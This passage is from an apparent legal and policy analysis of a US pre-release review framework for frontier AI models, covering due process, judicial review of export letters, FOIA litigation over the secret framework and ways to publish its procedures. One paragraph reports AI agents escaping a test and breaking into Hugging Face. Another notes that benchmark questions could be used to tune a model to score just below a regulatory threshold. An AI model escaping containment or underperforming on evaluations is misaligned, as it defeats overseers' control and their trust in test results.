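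AI developers have no licence, so they also lack a licensee's protections. A station can stay on the air while its renewal is pending, and the FCC must normally hold a hearing before it refuses one. ABC's eight stations kept broadcasting throughout the early review, whereas Anthropic's two models went offline the day the company received its export letter.

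## Due process and access to the courts

No statute gives AI developers the kind of procedural rights that kept ABC's stations on the air. A developer that thinks officials have treated it unfairly must start with the Fifth Amendment, which bars the federal government from taking "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". Getting a court to hear the claim may be harder than proving it.

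### What a developer could lose

Due process protects only interests that the law already recognises. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a university decided not to rehire a teacher after his one-year contract. The Supreme Court held that the university owed him no hearing because, although he had hoped for a second year, he had no legal claim to one.

A developer owns its model before launch. It normally has copyright in the code and keeps the weights as a trade secret. Its claim to release the model on a particular date is weaker. No law requires permission to sell software, and selling is a normal right of ownership. But in *College Savings Bank v. Florida Prepaid* (1999), the Supreme Court said that a company's assets are property, while the activity of doing business or making a profit is not. OpenAI kept all its assets during the 12-day delay in releasing GPT-5.6 and mostly lost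 sales.

A developer could also claim a liberty interest in pursuing its business, but a company that can still sell its older models would struggle to show that the government had shut it out of its trade. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), the Court held that damage to reputation alone did not deprive a man of liberty or property after police circulated a flyer labelling him an active shoplifter. Courts have since looked for a stigma combined with a change in legal status. Anthropic might be able to show both, because an official blamed its "recklessness" for a new licence requirement. The label "covered frontier model" carries little stigma, because it mainly indicates that a model is very capable.

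Once a model is on sale, the developer has contracts with customers, and the Supreme Court has treated valid contracts as property since at least 1934. The government could answer that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations, as the Court held in *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a case about imported tea. That holding does not cover Anthropic's contracts with Americans, though officials could say that Anthropic suspended those contracts itself.

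Mark and Scher considered a possible law requiring approval for AI models and thought it would raise negligible due process concerns. They still advised regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins. Executive Order 14409 does neither. A developer that agreed to wait would also struggle to argue that the government deprived it of anything, unless it shows that officials coerced it.

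### The wind farms in Oregon

The closest precedent is *Ralls v. CFIUS*, which the federal appeals court in Washington decided in July 2014. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of departments that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks. In March 2012 Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, in or near restricted airspace and a Navy bombing range. Wang (2016) recounts that the project moved to a new site to satisfy the Navy and that Ralls said foreign investors owned dozens of other projects nearby. In September President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects within 90 days.

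Ralls had sent the committee a written filing, made a presentation and answered questions, but it had not seen the evidence. The court held that this violated due process, because Ralls could not address concerns it didn't know about. According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the government must tell a company what action it is taking, give it the unclassified evidence, and let it rebut that evidence before the president issues an order. National security justified withholding only the classified evidence. The judges did not review whether the wind farms were dangerous, which they considered a matter for the president.

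The government also argued that Ralls had accepted the risk by buying the farms without first asking for approval. The court rejected this, partly because the committee's rules let companies file either before or after a purchase. A developer that launches a model without using the voluntary framework could similarly argue that it was not required to seek review first.

The ruling also gives developers a reason to launch before consulting officials. Wakeman (2014), in *Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS*, noted that Ralls's rights depended on having completed its purchase, and suggested that other companies might now wait until after a deal to file. Similarly, Anthropic already had customers it could lose when it received the export letter, while OpenAI only had plans to release GPT-5.6. A developer that brings its model to officials early, as the order encourages, may therefore have weaker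 rights than one that doesn't.

Wang reports that a lower court ordered the government to give Ralls the unclassified material, let the company respond, and have the president reconsider. The parties settled confidentially in October 2015, three years after Obama's order, a delay that would leave a frontier model long out of date.

### Weighing the June shutdown

Courts decide how much procedure is due using the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how much that risk would fall with more procedure, and the government's interest, including the cost of the extra procedure. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without a hearing. The Court held that a hearing afterwards was enough, partly because he would receive back payments if he won.

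Anthropic's interest was large. The appeals court had required the government to provide notice and access to evidence when $6 million of Ralls's property was at stake, and in an earlier case when an organisation's small bank account was. Anthropic lost the use of two leading models for 18 days, and unlike Eldridge it had no obvious way to recover its losses afterwards. The government would stress that Anthropic's loss was temporary, whereas Ralls had to sell its projects.

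The risk of error also looks high, because the two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Rozenshtein described the letter as resting on "contested technical facts". If officials had given Anthropic the details in writing, its engineers could have checked how serious the jailbreak was within hours by running the same requests on older models. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The letter also covered Mythos, although the reported weakness was in Fable's safeguards and only a few organisations had Mythos.

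Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision in July. According to S&P Global, he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and that the Commerce Department does such assessments at CAISI. A risk evaluation is a better basis than a complaint from Amazon alone, but his account is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that CAISI's researchers thought the safeguards extraordinarily strong. An exchange of evidence could have resolved this conflict.

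In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a judge eventually required the government to submit its evidence and reasons for calling the company a supply-chain risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California observed in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) that "the record is slim".

The government's interest in speed was strong if officials were right about the jailbreak, since criminals could have used the technique while the lawyers corresponded. Courts accept that some dangers require action before a hearing. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let the city destroy food it considered rotten before the owner had a hearing. But while urgency can justify acting before hearing from the company, it doesn't explain why officials couldn't put their reasons in the letter.

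A court would therefore probably have allowed an immediate suspension if officials had explained it promptly. It is less certain that they did. Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence by 12 June, but it then spent two weeks working on the problem with the government and Amazon, so it evidently learned what the technique was. Ralls never learned that much about the government's concerns. Anthropic's due process claim looks good for the first few days and weaker by the end of the month.

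### A threshold that developers can't read

Due process also requires fair notice, which means people must be able to find out what the law demands before the government punishes them. Vague rules fail this requirement and make it easy for officials to enforce the law arbitrarily. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside indecency findings against two networks because the commission had tightened its policy on brief swearing and nudity only after the broadcasts.

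The benchmark that identifies a covered frontier model is classified. The secrecy alone is probably lawful, because the order does not penalize releasing a covered model and a developer may ask whether its model qualifies. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that the NSA can assess a model whether or not the developer takes part, and does not have to share the result.

The difficulty comes if officials penalise developers that stay out of the review. According to S&P Global, Kessler suggested in his testimony that they might, saying BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of models whose developers ignore the order's pathway. A developer might wrongly conclude that its model falls below the threshold, launch it, and receive an export letter for skipping the review. It could fairly complain that it had no way of knowing the rule, though the government would reply that the developer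 could have asked.

The June letter raises a different notice problem. BIS had told companies in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions were still on the bureau's website. Punishing Anthropic for giving foreigners access before 12 June would clearly have been unfair. But the letter named the models and applied only from then on, so it gave notice of a new duty, even though the duty itself was doubtful. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary control with technical parameters, which would tell every developer which capabilities worry the government.

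### Five acts and the test for finality

A developer that wants to challenge an agency under the APA normally needs a final agency action. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and either determines rights or obligations or has legal consequences. In that case, ranchers challenged a wildlife agency's opinion on how a dam project affected endangered fish. The opinion was formally advice to another agency, but it was final because it changed what the other agency could lawfully do.

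An evaluation result from CAISI almost certainly fails the test for final agency action. The testing may be complete, but the result leaves the developer as free to launch as before. If a bad result led to an export letter, the result would be evidence in a challenge to the letter.

**A designation as a covered model** is closer to final agency action. The NSA director makes the determination and the order provides no appeal, so the decision looks complete. The argument that it has legal consequences would rely on *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), in which companies that wanted to mine peat in Minnesota challenged a finding by the Corps that their land contained protected waters. The Supreme Court held that the finding was final. It had legal consequences because it denied the companies the five-year protection from government enforcement suits that a favourable finding would have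 given them. The companies could sue without first applying for an expensive permit, or digging without one and risking heavy fines.

Designating a model as covered has no such effect under the text of the order. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted in Breaking Defense, objected that being labelled a covered model "isn't voluntary at all", but an involuntary label can still have no legal consequences. The unpublished framework could change this. If it protects developers who complete the review from export controls, a designation determines what a developer must do to earn that protection, and *Hawkes* would fit quite well. Kessler's remark suggests such a bargain but doesn't establish that it exists.

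**A request to delay** a release is harder to challenge. In 2009, the Federal Trade Commission's staff wrote that robocall rules did not cover software that lets callers play recorded clips to the people they phone. In 2016, the staff reversed that view in a letter that gave the industry six months to comply. A trade association sued, and in *Soundboard Association v. FTC* (2018) the federal appeals court in Washington held, two to one, that the letter was not final agency action because it was staff advice that the commission had not adopted. An AI tester's suggestion to wait a few weeks is even less formal than that letter.

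A request from Howard Lutnick is more than staff advice because he runs the Commerce Department, but it has no legal effect. A developer that ignores it breaks no rule, and courts don't usually treat practical pressure as a legal consequence. A First Amendment claim over coercion doesn't require final agency action, which is one reason it is important here.

**An is-informed letter** easily passes both parts of the test. According to the copy that News Times describes, the June letter told Anthropic that "until further notice" it must apply for a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Officials could revise the letter later, but *Hawkes* held that the possibility of revision does not make a decision tentative. However, Congress has exempted export controls from the APA, so a court would not apply the test to this letter.

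The finality of **a clearance for release** under *Bennett* depends on whether the developer legally needed it. Lutnick's notice of 30 June said that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). The notice had clear legal consequences because it removed a duty. The reported clearance for GPT-5.6 did not have that effect, since OpenAI had no legal duty to wait. It might meet the APA's broad definition of a licence and still not be final.

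### When the White House does the asking

In *Franklin v. Massachusetts*, Massachusetts challenged how officials had counted federal employees overseas in the 1990 census, after which the state lost a House seat. The commerce secretary sent the census figures to the president, who reported each state's number of seats to Congress. The Supreme Court held that the secretary's report was not final agency action, because the president could have ordered changes to it, and that the APA did not cover the president's report to Congress.

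Officials could organise the AI review in the same way without meaning to avoid the courts. Suppose the NSA and CAISI test a model and report to the White House, and the president then asks the developer to wait. The agencies have only advised, and the president isn't an agency, so the developer has nothing to challenge under the APA. Wang argued that CFIUS recommendations should count as final agency action because presidents rely on them and most investors abandon a deal once they hear an adverse view. The practical point is good, but the argument would be hard to win under *Franklin*.

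The request to OpenAI came from two White House offices, not from the president. To decide whether such an office is an agency, courts ask whether it has real authority of its own or only advises the president. In *Soucie v. David* (1971), the appeals court in Washington treated the predecessor of the Office of Science and Technology Policy as an agency. The status of the National Cyber Director's office, which Congress created in 2021, is less settled.

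*Franklin* allows constitutional claims, and a company can also sue the official who carries out a president's unlawful order. Steel companies did this in 1952, when they sued the commerce secretary over President Truman's seizure of their mills. An AI developer that agrees to a White House request carries it out itself, so there may be no official to sue.

### The export statute's exemption

Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts "the functions exercised under" the Export Control Reform Act from most of the APA, including its rules on public comment and judicial review. The previous statute, from 1979, also exempted the Commerce Department's actions from review under the APA, and the National Academies noted that it was the only major export control law to do so.

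The one exception, which is of some use to developers, is that the department can impose a civil penalty only after notice and a formal hearing. But a developer gets that hearing only if it is accused of breaking an export letter, and a wilful violation is also a crime.

A company can still argue that the department went beyond its powers, but Judge Katsas (2022) explains in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* how hard it is to win that way. Commerce had put a Chinese textile company on an export blacklist, alleging forced labour. The company argued that the section on the list mentioned threats such as terrorism but not human rights. To win, it had to show that Commerce had violated a specific prohibition in the statute that was "clear and mandatory", not just that Commerce had misread the law. It lost, partly because another clause lets the secretary take any other action that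 is necessary to carry out the Act and not prohibited by law. Katsas repeated an earlier court's description of such claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a phrase the Supreme Court approved in 2025.

The best argument against the June letter is that using Fable isn't an export. That argument rests largely on how Commerce's regulations define "release", and Katsas doubted that a company could bring this kind of claim over a breach of regulations. A developer would do better to argue that Commerce skipped a step the statute requires. House members raised this issue on 18 June, when they asked whether the department had followed the Act's interagency and public notice process for emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo). Kessler denies that the law required an interagency review, so a court would have to decide whether the statute clearly required one.

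The Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024), which ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, may not help challengers much. Judge Katsas had already held that claims that an agency exceeded its authority are harder to win than ordinary claims were under the earlier deference rule. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, however, thinks the decision leaves the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exposed because the bureau relies on broad terms such as "national security".

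Older cases are more encouraging. Wang notes that one appeals court, applying the 1979 statute, found that the commerce secretary had exceeded his powers in an enforcement case. Another said in 1992 that judges could step in if the department refused licences to a minority group or used export controls for reasons other than national security. An export letter might fall within the second example if the developer could prove that it was punishment for refusing a delay.

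Constitutional claims probably survive section 4821 in full, because it only makes parts of the APA inapplicable and doesn't mention the Constitution. The statute in Ralls expressly barred review of the president's actions, but the appeals court still heard the due process claim because it found no clear and convincing evidence that Congress had meant to exclude it. A claim about missing notice and evidence is therefore stronger than one about the meaning of "export", although the legal doubts about "export" attracted more attention in June.

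### Who could bring the case

A plaintiff needs standing, and under the APA its interest must also arguably be among those the relevant statute protects. A developer that receives an export letter easily has standing, but one that officials have merely designated may not, unless the designation has harmed it.

Customers sometimes have standing to sue. *Bennett* allowed ranchers to sue over advice that one agency had given another, because the advice had a "determinative or coercive effect" on the agency that supplied their water. Legion told the court that it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable, according to MLex. The government could reply that the letter covered only foreigners and that Anthropic chose to shut everyone out, but that seems weak because Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from the rest and Legion had Canadian developers. A customer waiting for an unreleased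 model has a harder case to make, because it has no contract for that model and must prove that officials caused the delay. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* lost because they couldn't prove that kind of link.

Companies have had some success in court challenging government decisions that help their competitors. In *Association of Data Processing v. Camp* (1970), the Supreme Court let data processing companies challenge a ruling that allowed banks to compete with them. If officials left a cybersecurity company off a list of trusted partners but approved its competitor, the company could claim a similar injury. It would also have to show that officials, not the developer, made the choice. A rival developer would have a weaker case. It benefits when the government holds back a competitor's model, and if the government clears the model, it would struggle to object that officials permitted something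 no law forbids.

The case may also end before a judge decides it, as Legion's did. Courts can still hear a challenge to an action that has ended if it was of a short-lived kind and is likely to recur against the same plaintiff. CFIUS's order against Ralls lasted 57 days before the president replaced it, and the appeals court allowed Ralls to keep challenging it, noting that two years is usually too short for full litigation. Anthropic releases models often enough to argue that it could face another letter, but an export letter has no fixed term, so it may not qualify as short-lived. A court could also refuse to let the government end a case just by withdrawing a letter it remained free to send again.

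### Protections that fit within days

Officials have good reasons to resist long procedures. A dangerous model can do harm within hours of its release, and publishing the details of a jailbreak would help attackers use it. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) argued that speed may be the most important quality in an AI regulator. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Judges know less about hacking than the NSA does, and the appeals court was right in *Ralls* not to second-guess the security judgement itself.

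These are arguments against a trial before every decision, but many protections take far less time. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) asks for written notice, a chance to respond and fix the problem, defined timelines and an appeal. It warns that developers may share less about weaknesses in their models if cooperation leads to a shutdown. Giving written reasons would take officials almost no extra time, because they have to write a letter anyway.

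Secrecy is also a weak reason for keeping the evidence from the developer, because its engineers can't fix a jailbreak they haven't seen. Officials could show classified material only to company staff with security clearances, and a judge could read it in private.

Aviation law shows that even an appeal can be quick. The Federal Aviation Administration can ground a pilot immediately in an emergency. The pilot then has 48 hours to ask a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether the emergency is real. The board must rule on that question within five days and decide the whole case within 60. With the same right, Anthropic could have had an independent ruling by about 19 June, a week before Lutnick's second letter. However, the board reviews pilots' cases regularly, and nobody outside the government and the developers has comparable experience with frontier models.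 War on the Rocks (2026) proposes creating a security review agency for AI by statute, which could gain that experience.

An export letter could also expire after two weeks unless an official renewed it and gave reasons, and it could state the criteria the developer must meet to have it lifted. House members asked Lutnick for those criteria and for the name of whoever would decide.

The administration could adopt all of this without Congress, but a developer might not be able to enforce it. The order creates no rights against the government, and after *Changji* a company would have trouble suing Commerce for breaking its own export regulations. If Congress wrote a deadline into the export statute, courts could enforce it because it would be a clear and mandatory command.

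## Public accountability when the rules are secret

Written reasons and a quick appeal would help a developer in a dispute with officials, but they would do little for a voter who wonders whether the government is favouring certain companies, because the public can't read the framework officials are applying.

The Dutch political scientist Mark Bovens gave a widely used definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Under this definition, an official must explain a decision to someone who can question and judge it, and the official may then face consequences.

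### Who explains and who judges

Several officials could explain a decision to the public, but the order requires none of them to do so. The NSA director decides which models are covered, the commerce secretary signed the June letters to Anthropic, and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) handles much of the contact with developers.

Congress, the courts and voters would normally judge a programme like this. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that secrecy prevents them from doing so, because Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, courts can't review decisions they can't identify, and excluded companies can't find out why they were excluded.

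The argument is a little overstated. Everyone could see that Fable had gone offline in June. House members questioned the commerce secretary within six days, and Legion sued within eleven days. But most decisions under the framework have no such visible effect. If officials decide that a regional power company shouldn't get a model early, the company may never learn that anyone considered it.

Developers know more about the review process than anyone else outside government, and they could tell the public. OpenAI criticised it when launching GPT-5.6. But developers need officials' goodwill for the next launch, and they may like having information that their smaller competitors lack.

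### The lawsuit over the framework

On 7 August 2026, four days after the White House confirmed that the framework was finished, Protect Democracy requested it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask for federal agencies' records. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), sent to ONCD, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and BIS, sought the framework's text, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for it. It also sought similar records on GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House launched in July under section 2 of the same order.

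An agency normally has 20 working days to answer a records request. If the requester claims urgency, the agency must decide within ten days whether to move faster. ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources to find and review the records. BIS and the Treasury missed the ten-day deadline, and the science office asked Protect Democracy to resubmit its request by another route.

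Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, in *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*, and asked the court to order the records released by the end of the month. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argued that each new model goes through the review under rules that nobody can examine in time to matter, and that California legislators were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones.

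The worry about delay is reasonable. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the government's backlog of FOIA requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete even a simple request. Google announced two leading models in the twelve weeks that Protect Democracy waited for a full answer.

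The government answered on 30 October. The Information reported that it declined to produce key documents despite an agreement it had made with Protect Democracy in September. Protect Democracy had by then narrowed its request to four categories, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld them all. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by 6 November.

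### What the index of withheld records reveals

An agency that withholds records in a lawsuit normally has to provide a *Vaughn* index, which describes each record and explains why it was withheld. The index in this case lists the seven-page framework, the 28 messages clearing trusted partners, and a seven-page draft of an executive order dated 24 May. Of the messages, 27 are emails and one is a letter from the Commerce Department.

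The messages are the most informative entries. They run from 25 June to 17 September, averaging one every three days. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely in early July, so officials kept clearing partners for more than two months after the last publicly known dispute. The messages may have continued after 17 September, since that date is only two days after the parties told the court about the narrower request and may just be when officials stopped searching.

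The index also helps show who chooses the partners. The government says it is withholding the names because they come from confidential customer lists that ONCD received. So developers seem to have proposed their own customers, and officials replied with the ones they had cleared. This fits Altman's reported description of the government approving access customer by customer. But the index doesn't show whether officials ever rejected anyone, or how many models the 28 messages concern.

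Protect Democracy asked for records identifying the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE, and the only one the government offered was the draft order. Bot Mutiny reports that the draft includes discussion between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on the law. The signed order names no statute that authorises the review, and the four agencies apparently have no later document that does. A fuller analysis may exist at the NSA or the Justice Department, neither of which is a defendant.

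### How strong are the government's reasons?

The government cited FOIA Exemptions 1, 3 and 5 to withhold the framework, Exemptions 1, 3 and 4 to withhold the messages, and Exemption 5 to withhold the draft order.

**Exemption 1** covers properly classified information. This is the hardest claim for Protect Democracy to defeat, because judges usually defer to officials about what would harm national security. But the executive order classifies only the benchmark and threshold, and in August a White House official spoke of the framework as though it were unclassified, telling Axios that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone". By 30 October the government was claiming that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

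The change could have an innocent explanation. The official may have been speaking loosely, or the framework may repeat part of the classified threshold. Officials could also have classified the threshold later. President Obama's 2009 order on classification lets an agency classify a document even after someone has requested it, if a senior official takes part in the decision.

None of this easily explains why the government withheld all seven pages. FOIA requires an agency to release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, and the government says these pages contain no such part. Yet the executive order already discloses some of what the framework is supposed to contain, including the period of up to 30 days for government access. Protect Democracy's lawyers also cite press accounts that, during that period, developers would restrict their own employees'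 access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log every use.

**Exemption 3** covers information that another statute keeps secret. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects technical details of threats and defences that companies share with the government. It isn't obvious how the Act covers a list of customers or a framework that officials wrote themselves.

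**Exemption 4** covers confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else, and customer lists are a standard example. The case for withholding looks strong for the partners' names but weaker for the rest of each message, such as the date, the conditions and any reason the official gave, because that information came from the government.

**Exemption 5** protects internal government communications, including legal advice and discussion before a decision. It probably covers the draft order but fits the framework poorly, because the framework was final and officials had gone over it with companies. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court held that papers exchanged with outsiders pursuing their own interests are not internal to the government. If officials gave developers copies of the framework, the exemption should not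 apply to it.

The government also invokes the presidential communications privilege. In 2013 Ellen Huvelle, a federal judge in Washington, rejected that privilege for an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that the White House had circulated widely within the government. She criticised the idea that a president could use such unpublished orders to govern by "secret law". Her decision doesn't bind other judges, but the facts are similar, at least if the framework really was unclassified in August.

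### The letters and the replies

Members of Congress have had little more success than Protect Democracy. Duncan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* that the two Democrats and two Republicans in the House who questioned Howard Lutnick in June also asked whether rival companies should expect the same treatment as Anthropic. No written reply appears to be public, although Jeffrey Kessler answered some of the same questions in testimony in July.

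On 3 August five Democratic senators sent a letter with nine questions to six senior officials (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). The senators asked who makes decisions about models, on what legal authority, and how a company can contest those decisions. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days and allowed for a classified annex. They also warned that unpredictable restrictions would push customers toward Chinese models.

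In their seventh question, the senators asked how officials document changes that they request from a developer "formally or informally", especially when they mention a possible penalty. This may be the most important question for accountability, because FOIA gives access only to records that exist. If an official phones a developer and nobody takes notes, the public would not learn of the call even if a judge ordered the release of every document. There is no public sign that the senators received an answer.

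In September a broad coalition of 28 groups, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the president asking for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, noted that the members included the conservative-leaning Americans for Prosperity and R Street Institute as well as Public Citizen. The groups accepted that officials might have good reasons to withhold some portions. They also argued that Congress needs to see the framework before it writes its own rules, but seven weeks later the government withheld the whole document.

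Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that two Democratic senators sent another letter in October, this time about industry's influence on the framework.

Officials can ignore most of these letters without penalty because most were signed by Democrats, who were then in the minority in both houses. As The Next Web pointed out about a similar appeal, members of the minority party can't convene a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena. A committee chair who wanted the framework could demand it, and the administration would then have to negotiate or defend its refusal in court. Kessler's testimony is a small example of a hearing achieving more than a letter.

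### The law against secret rules

FOIA requires agencies to publish certain material even if no one requests it. Under 5 U.S.C. § 552(a)(1), an agency must publish its general policies and its procedures, including informal ones, in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Under § 552(a)(2), it must post online its other policy statements, staff instructions that affect the public, and final decisions in individual cases.

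The framework seems to be the kind of document Congress had in mind. It describes how a developer brings a model to the government, what happens next and how partners get access, which makes it a procedure and probably a general policy too. The word "voluntary" doesn't take it outside the section, because the section covers informal procedures and non-binding policies.

The section also says that if an agency should have published material but didn't, it may not use that material against a person who lacked actual and timely notice of its terms. The leading developers have met officials to discuss the framework, so they would have trouble claiming ignorance. A start-up that officials never invited would have a better case. If BIS penalised it for skipping a step in the framework, the start-up could argue that the government can't enforce a rule it kept secret.

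Courts have supported this principle in FOIA cases for decades. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975), the Supreme Court held that an agency can use Exemption 5 to withhold the drafts and arguments that came before a policy, but not its "working law", meaning the reasons and policies it actually applies. The framework is much closer to working law than the draft order is.

But the principle has a large gap, because FOIA's exemptions apply to the duty to publish as well as to requests. Officials can lawfully keep a properly classified policy secret even while they apply it, so much of the case depends on Exemption 1, which covers classified information.

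A ruling against the government might also have limited effect. The federal appeals court in Washington held in 2017 that under FOIA a judge can order an agency to give records to the person who sued, but not order the agency to publish them. Protect Democracy intends to publish whatever it receives, so this limit would matter mainly for later versions of the framework, which someone might have to request one by one.

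### Should Congress have received the framework?

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, before the rule can take effect. Congress can then cancel the rule by passing a joint resolution under a fast procedure that prevents a Senate filibuster. The president can veto the resolution.

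The Congressional Review Act defines a rule broadly enough to include much agency guidance. In 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a bulletin about discrimination in car loans and didn't send it to Congress, because it considered the bulletin non-binding. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2017 that the bulletin was a rule, and Congress cancelled it the following year.

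A similar argument could apply to the AI framework, which sets out how agencies will treat any developer that takes part. The administration has two good replies. The Act covers agencies but not the president, so officials could call the framework a White House document, although the order told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to produce it. The Act also exempts procedural rules that don't substantially affect the rights or obligations of people outside the agency. That exemption might well cover a framework that is voluntary in practice, but it would be harder to apply to one that determines which companies may use a model early.

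The 28 messages and the export letters almost certainly fall outside the Act, because it exempts rules that apply only to particular parties.

As far as is publicly known, no one has sent the framework to Congress under the Act, and Protect Democracy said in September that Congress had not seen it. A private group could do little about this, because the Act bars judicial review of whether an agency has complied, and most courts take that bar literally. But any member of Congress can ask the GAO for an opinion. Trump would presumably veto a resolution against his own framework, so the main benefit would be that the GAO and Congress could read it.

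### What secrecy protects

The case for keeping the benchmark secret is strong. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do well on them, or to do just badly enough to stay below the threshold. The questions could also leak into a model's training data by accident, making its score unreliable. Attackers could learn which kinds of intrusion the government considers newly possible, and perhaps which weaknesses worry it most.

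The partners' names are sensitive too. Developers don't want competitors to see their customer lists, and a hacker who knew that a small utility had early access to a model like Mythos would have a good reason to steal the utility's login details.

These reasons don't apply to every part of the review. An attacker would learn nothing useful from knowing how long officials have to decide, who makes the decision, whether a company can appeal or what the legal basis for the review is. If officials are relying on a statute, they can name it without revealing their lawyers' advice.

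These reasons also do not justify keeping the benchmark from Congress. The intelligence committees routinely read much more sensitive documents, and the five senators had offered to accept part of the answer in a classified annex.

Officials may also want secrecy to avoid a legal challenge, which is an understandable concern but unrelated to hackers. If they published the framework and it contained mandatory language, a developer could cite it in court as a binding rule that the agencies had made without public comment, as the power companies did in *Appalachian Power*.

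The secrecy may be spreading beyond the framework. According to Value The Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its evaluations of advanced models. Value The Markets is an investment site, not a first-hand source, so this needs confirmation. If it is true, the public will lose one of its few ways to check the testers' work.

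Private organisations have been more open about a comparable danger. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report on the incident, and two independent evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis. Protect Democracy cites these publications as evidence that disclosure helps researchers find and fix safety problems. An account of a past attack is easier to publish than a test still in use, but a description of the government's procedure could be much shorter and less technical than OpenAI's report.

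### What officials could publish

The government has published this kind of procedure before. When the NSA discovers a flaw in commercial software, officials decide whether to tell the manufacturer or keep it secret for use in spying. The rules for this decision were secret until the Electronic Frontier Foundation sued under FOIA in 2014 and obtained a redacted copy more than a year later. In 2017 the White House published an unclassified charter that named the agencies involved, the factors they weigh and the steps they follow, but kept the individual flaws secret. The AI framework involves similar information and some of the same agencies, so a charter for it seems feasible too.

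Officials could also publish counts of their decisions. CFIUS, whose cases are confidential, issues an annual public report on how many transactions it reviewed and how many the parties withdrew. A similar report on the AI review would give the number of models that developers submitted, the number the NSA designated, the number of partners that officials refused, and the average wait. Because there are so few developers, a monthly count might reveal which company had a model under review. An annual report that covered only released models would avoid most of this problem.

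The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes public criteria for trusted partners. NIST would write them after consulting the NSA and CISA, and base them on the function an organisation performs. For example, applicants might have to run part of the electricity grid and have staff who can repair software flaws quickly. A rural power company could then see whether it qualified and complain if officials passed it over, without anyone having to publish a customer list.

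The federation's other proposal is meant to let outsiders do some checking of the benchmark while it stays classified. The federation objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It wants the Defense Department to appoint research centres that work mainly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, to assess the standard. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

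The centres would be more independent of the developers than of the government. The NSA sponsors the computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses that the federation suggests, so that centre would be judging its sponsor's work. A centre with a different sponsor would be better. Having the assessor report to a congressional committee as well as to the agencies would also help, because the assessor can't impose consequences for the mistakes it finds.

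## How long an informal review lasts across administrations

If the White House published a charter for the AI review, the next president could withdraw it on inauguration day. That matters to developers, who plan models a year or more ahead, and to hospitals that expect early access and may hire people to use it.

A review is durable if it keeps working in much the same way after the officials who set it up have left or changed their minds. Durability can be judged separately for the institution (an office with staff and a budget), its purpose (what officials want from the tests) and its terms (practical matters such as who sees a model and for how long). Since 2023 the American testing body has survived a change of president, but its purpose and terms have kept changing.

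### What survived after 2023

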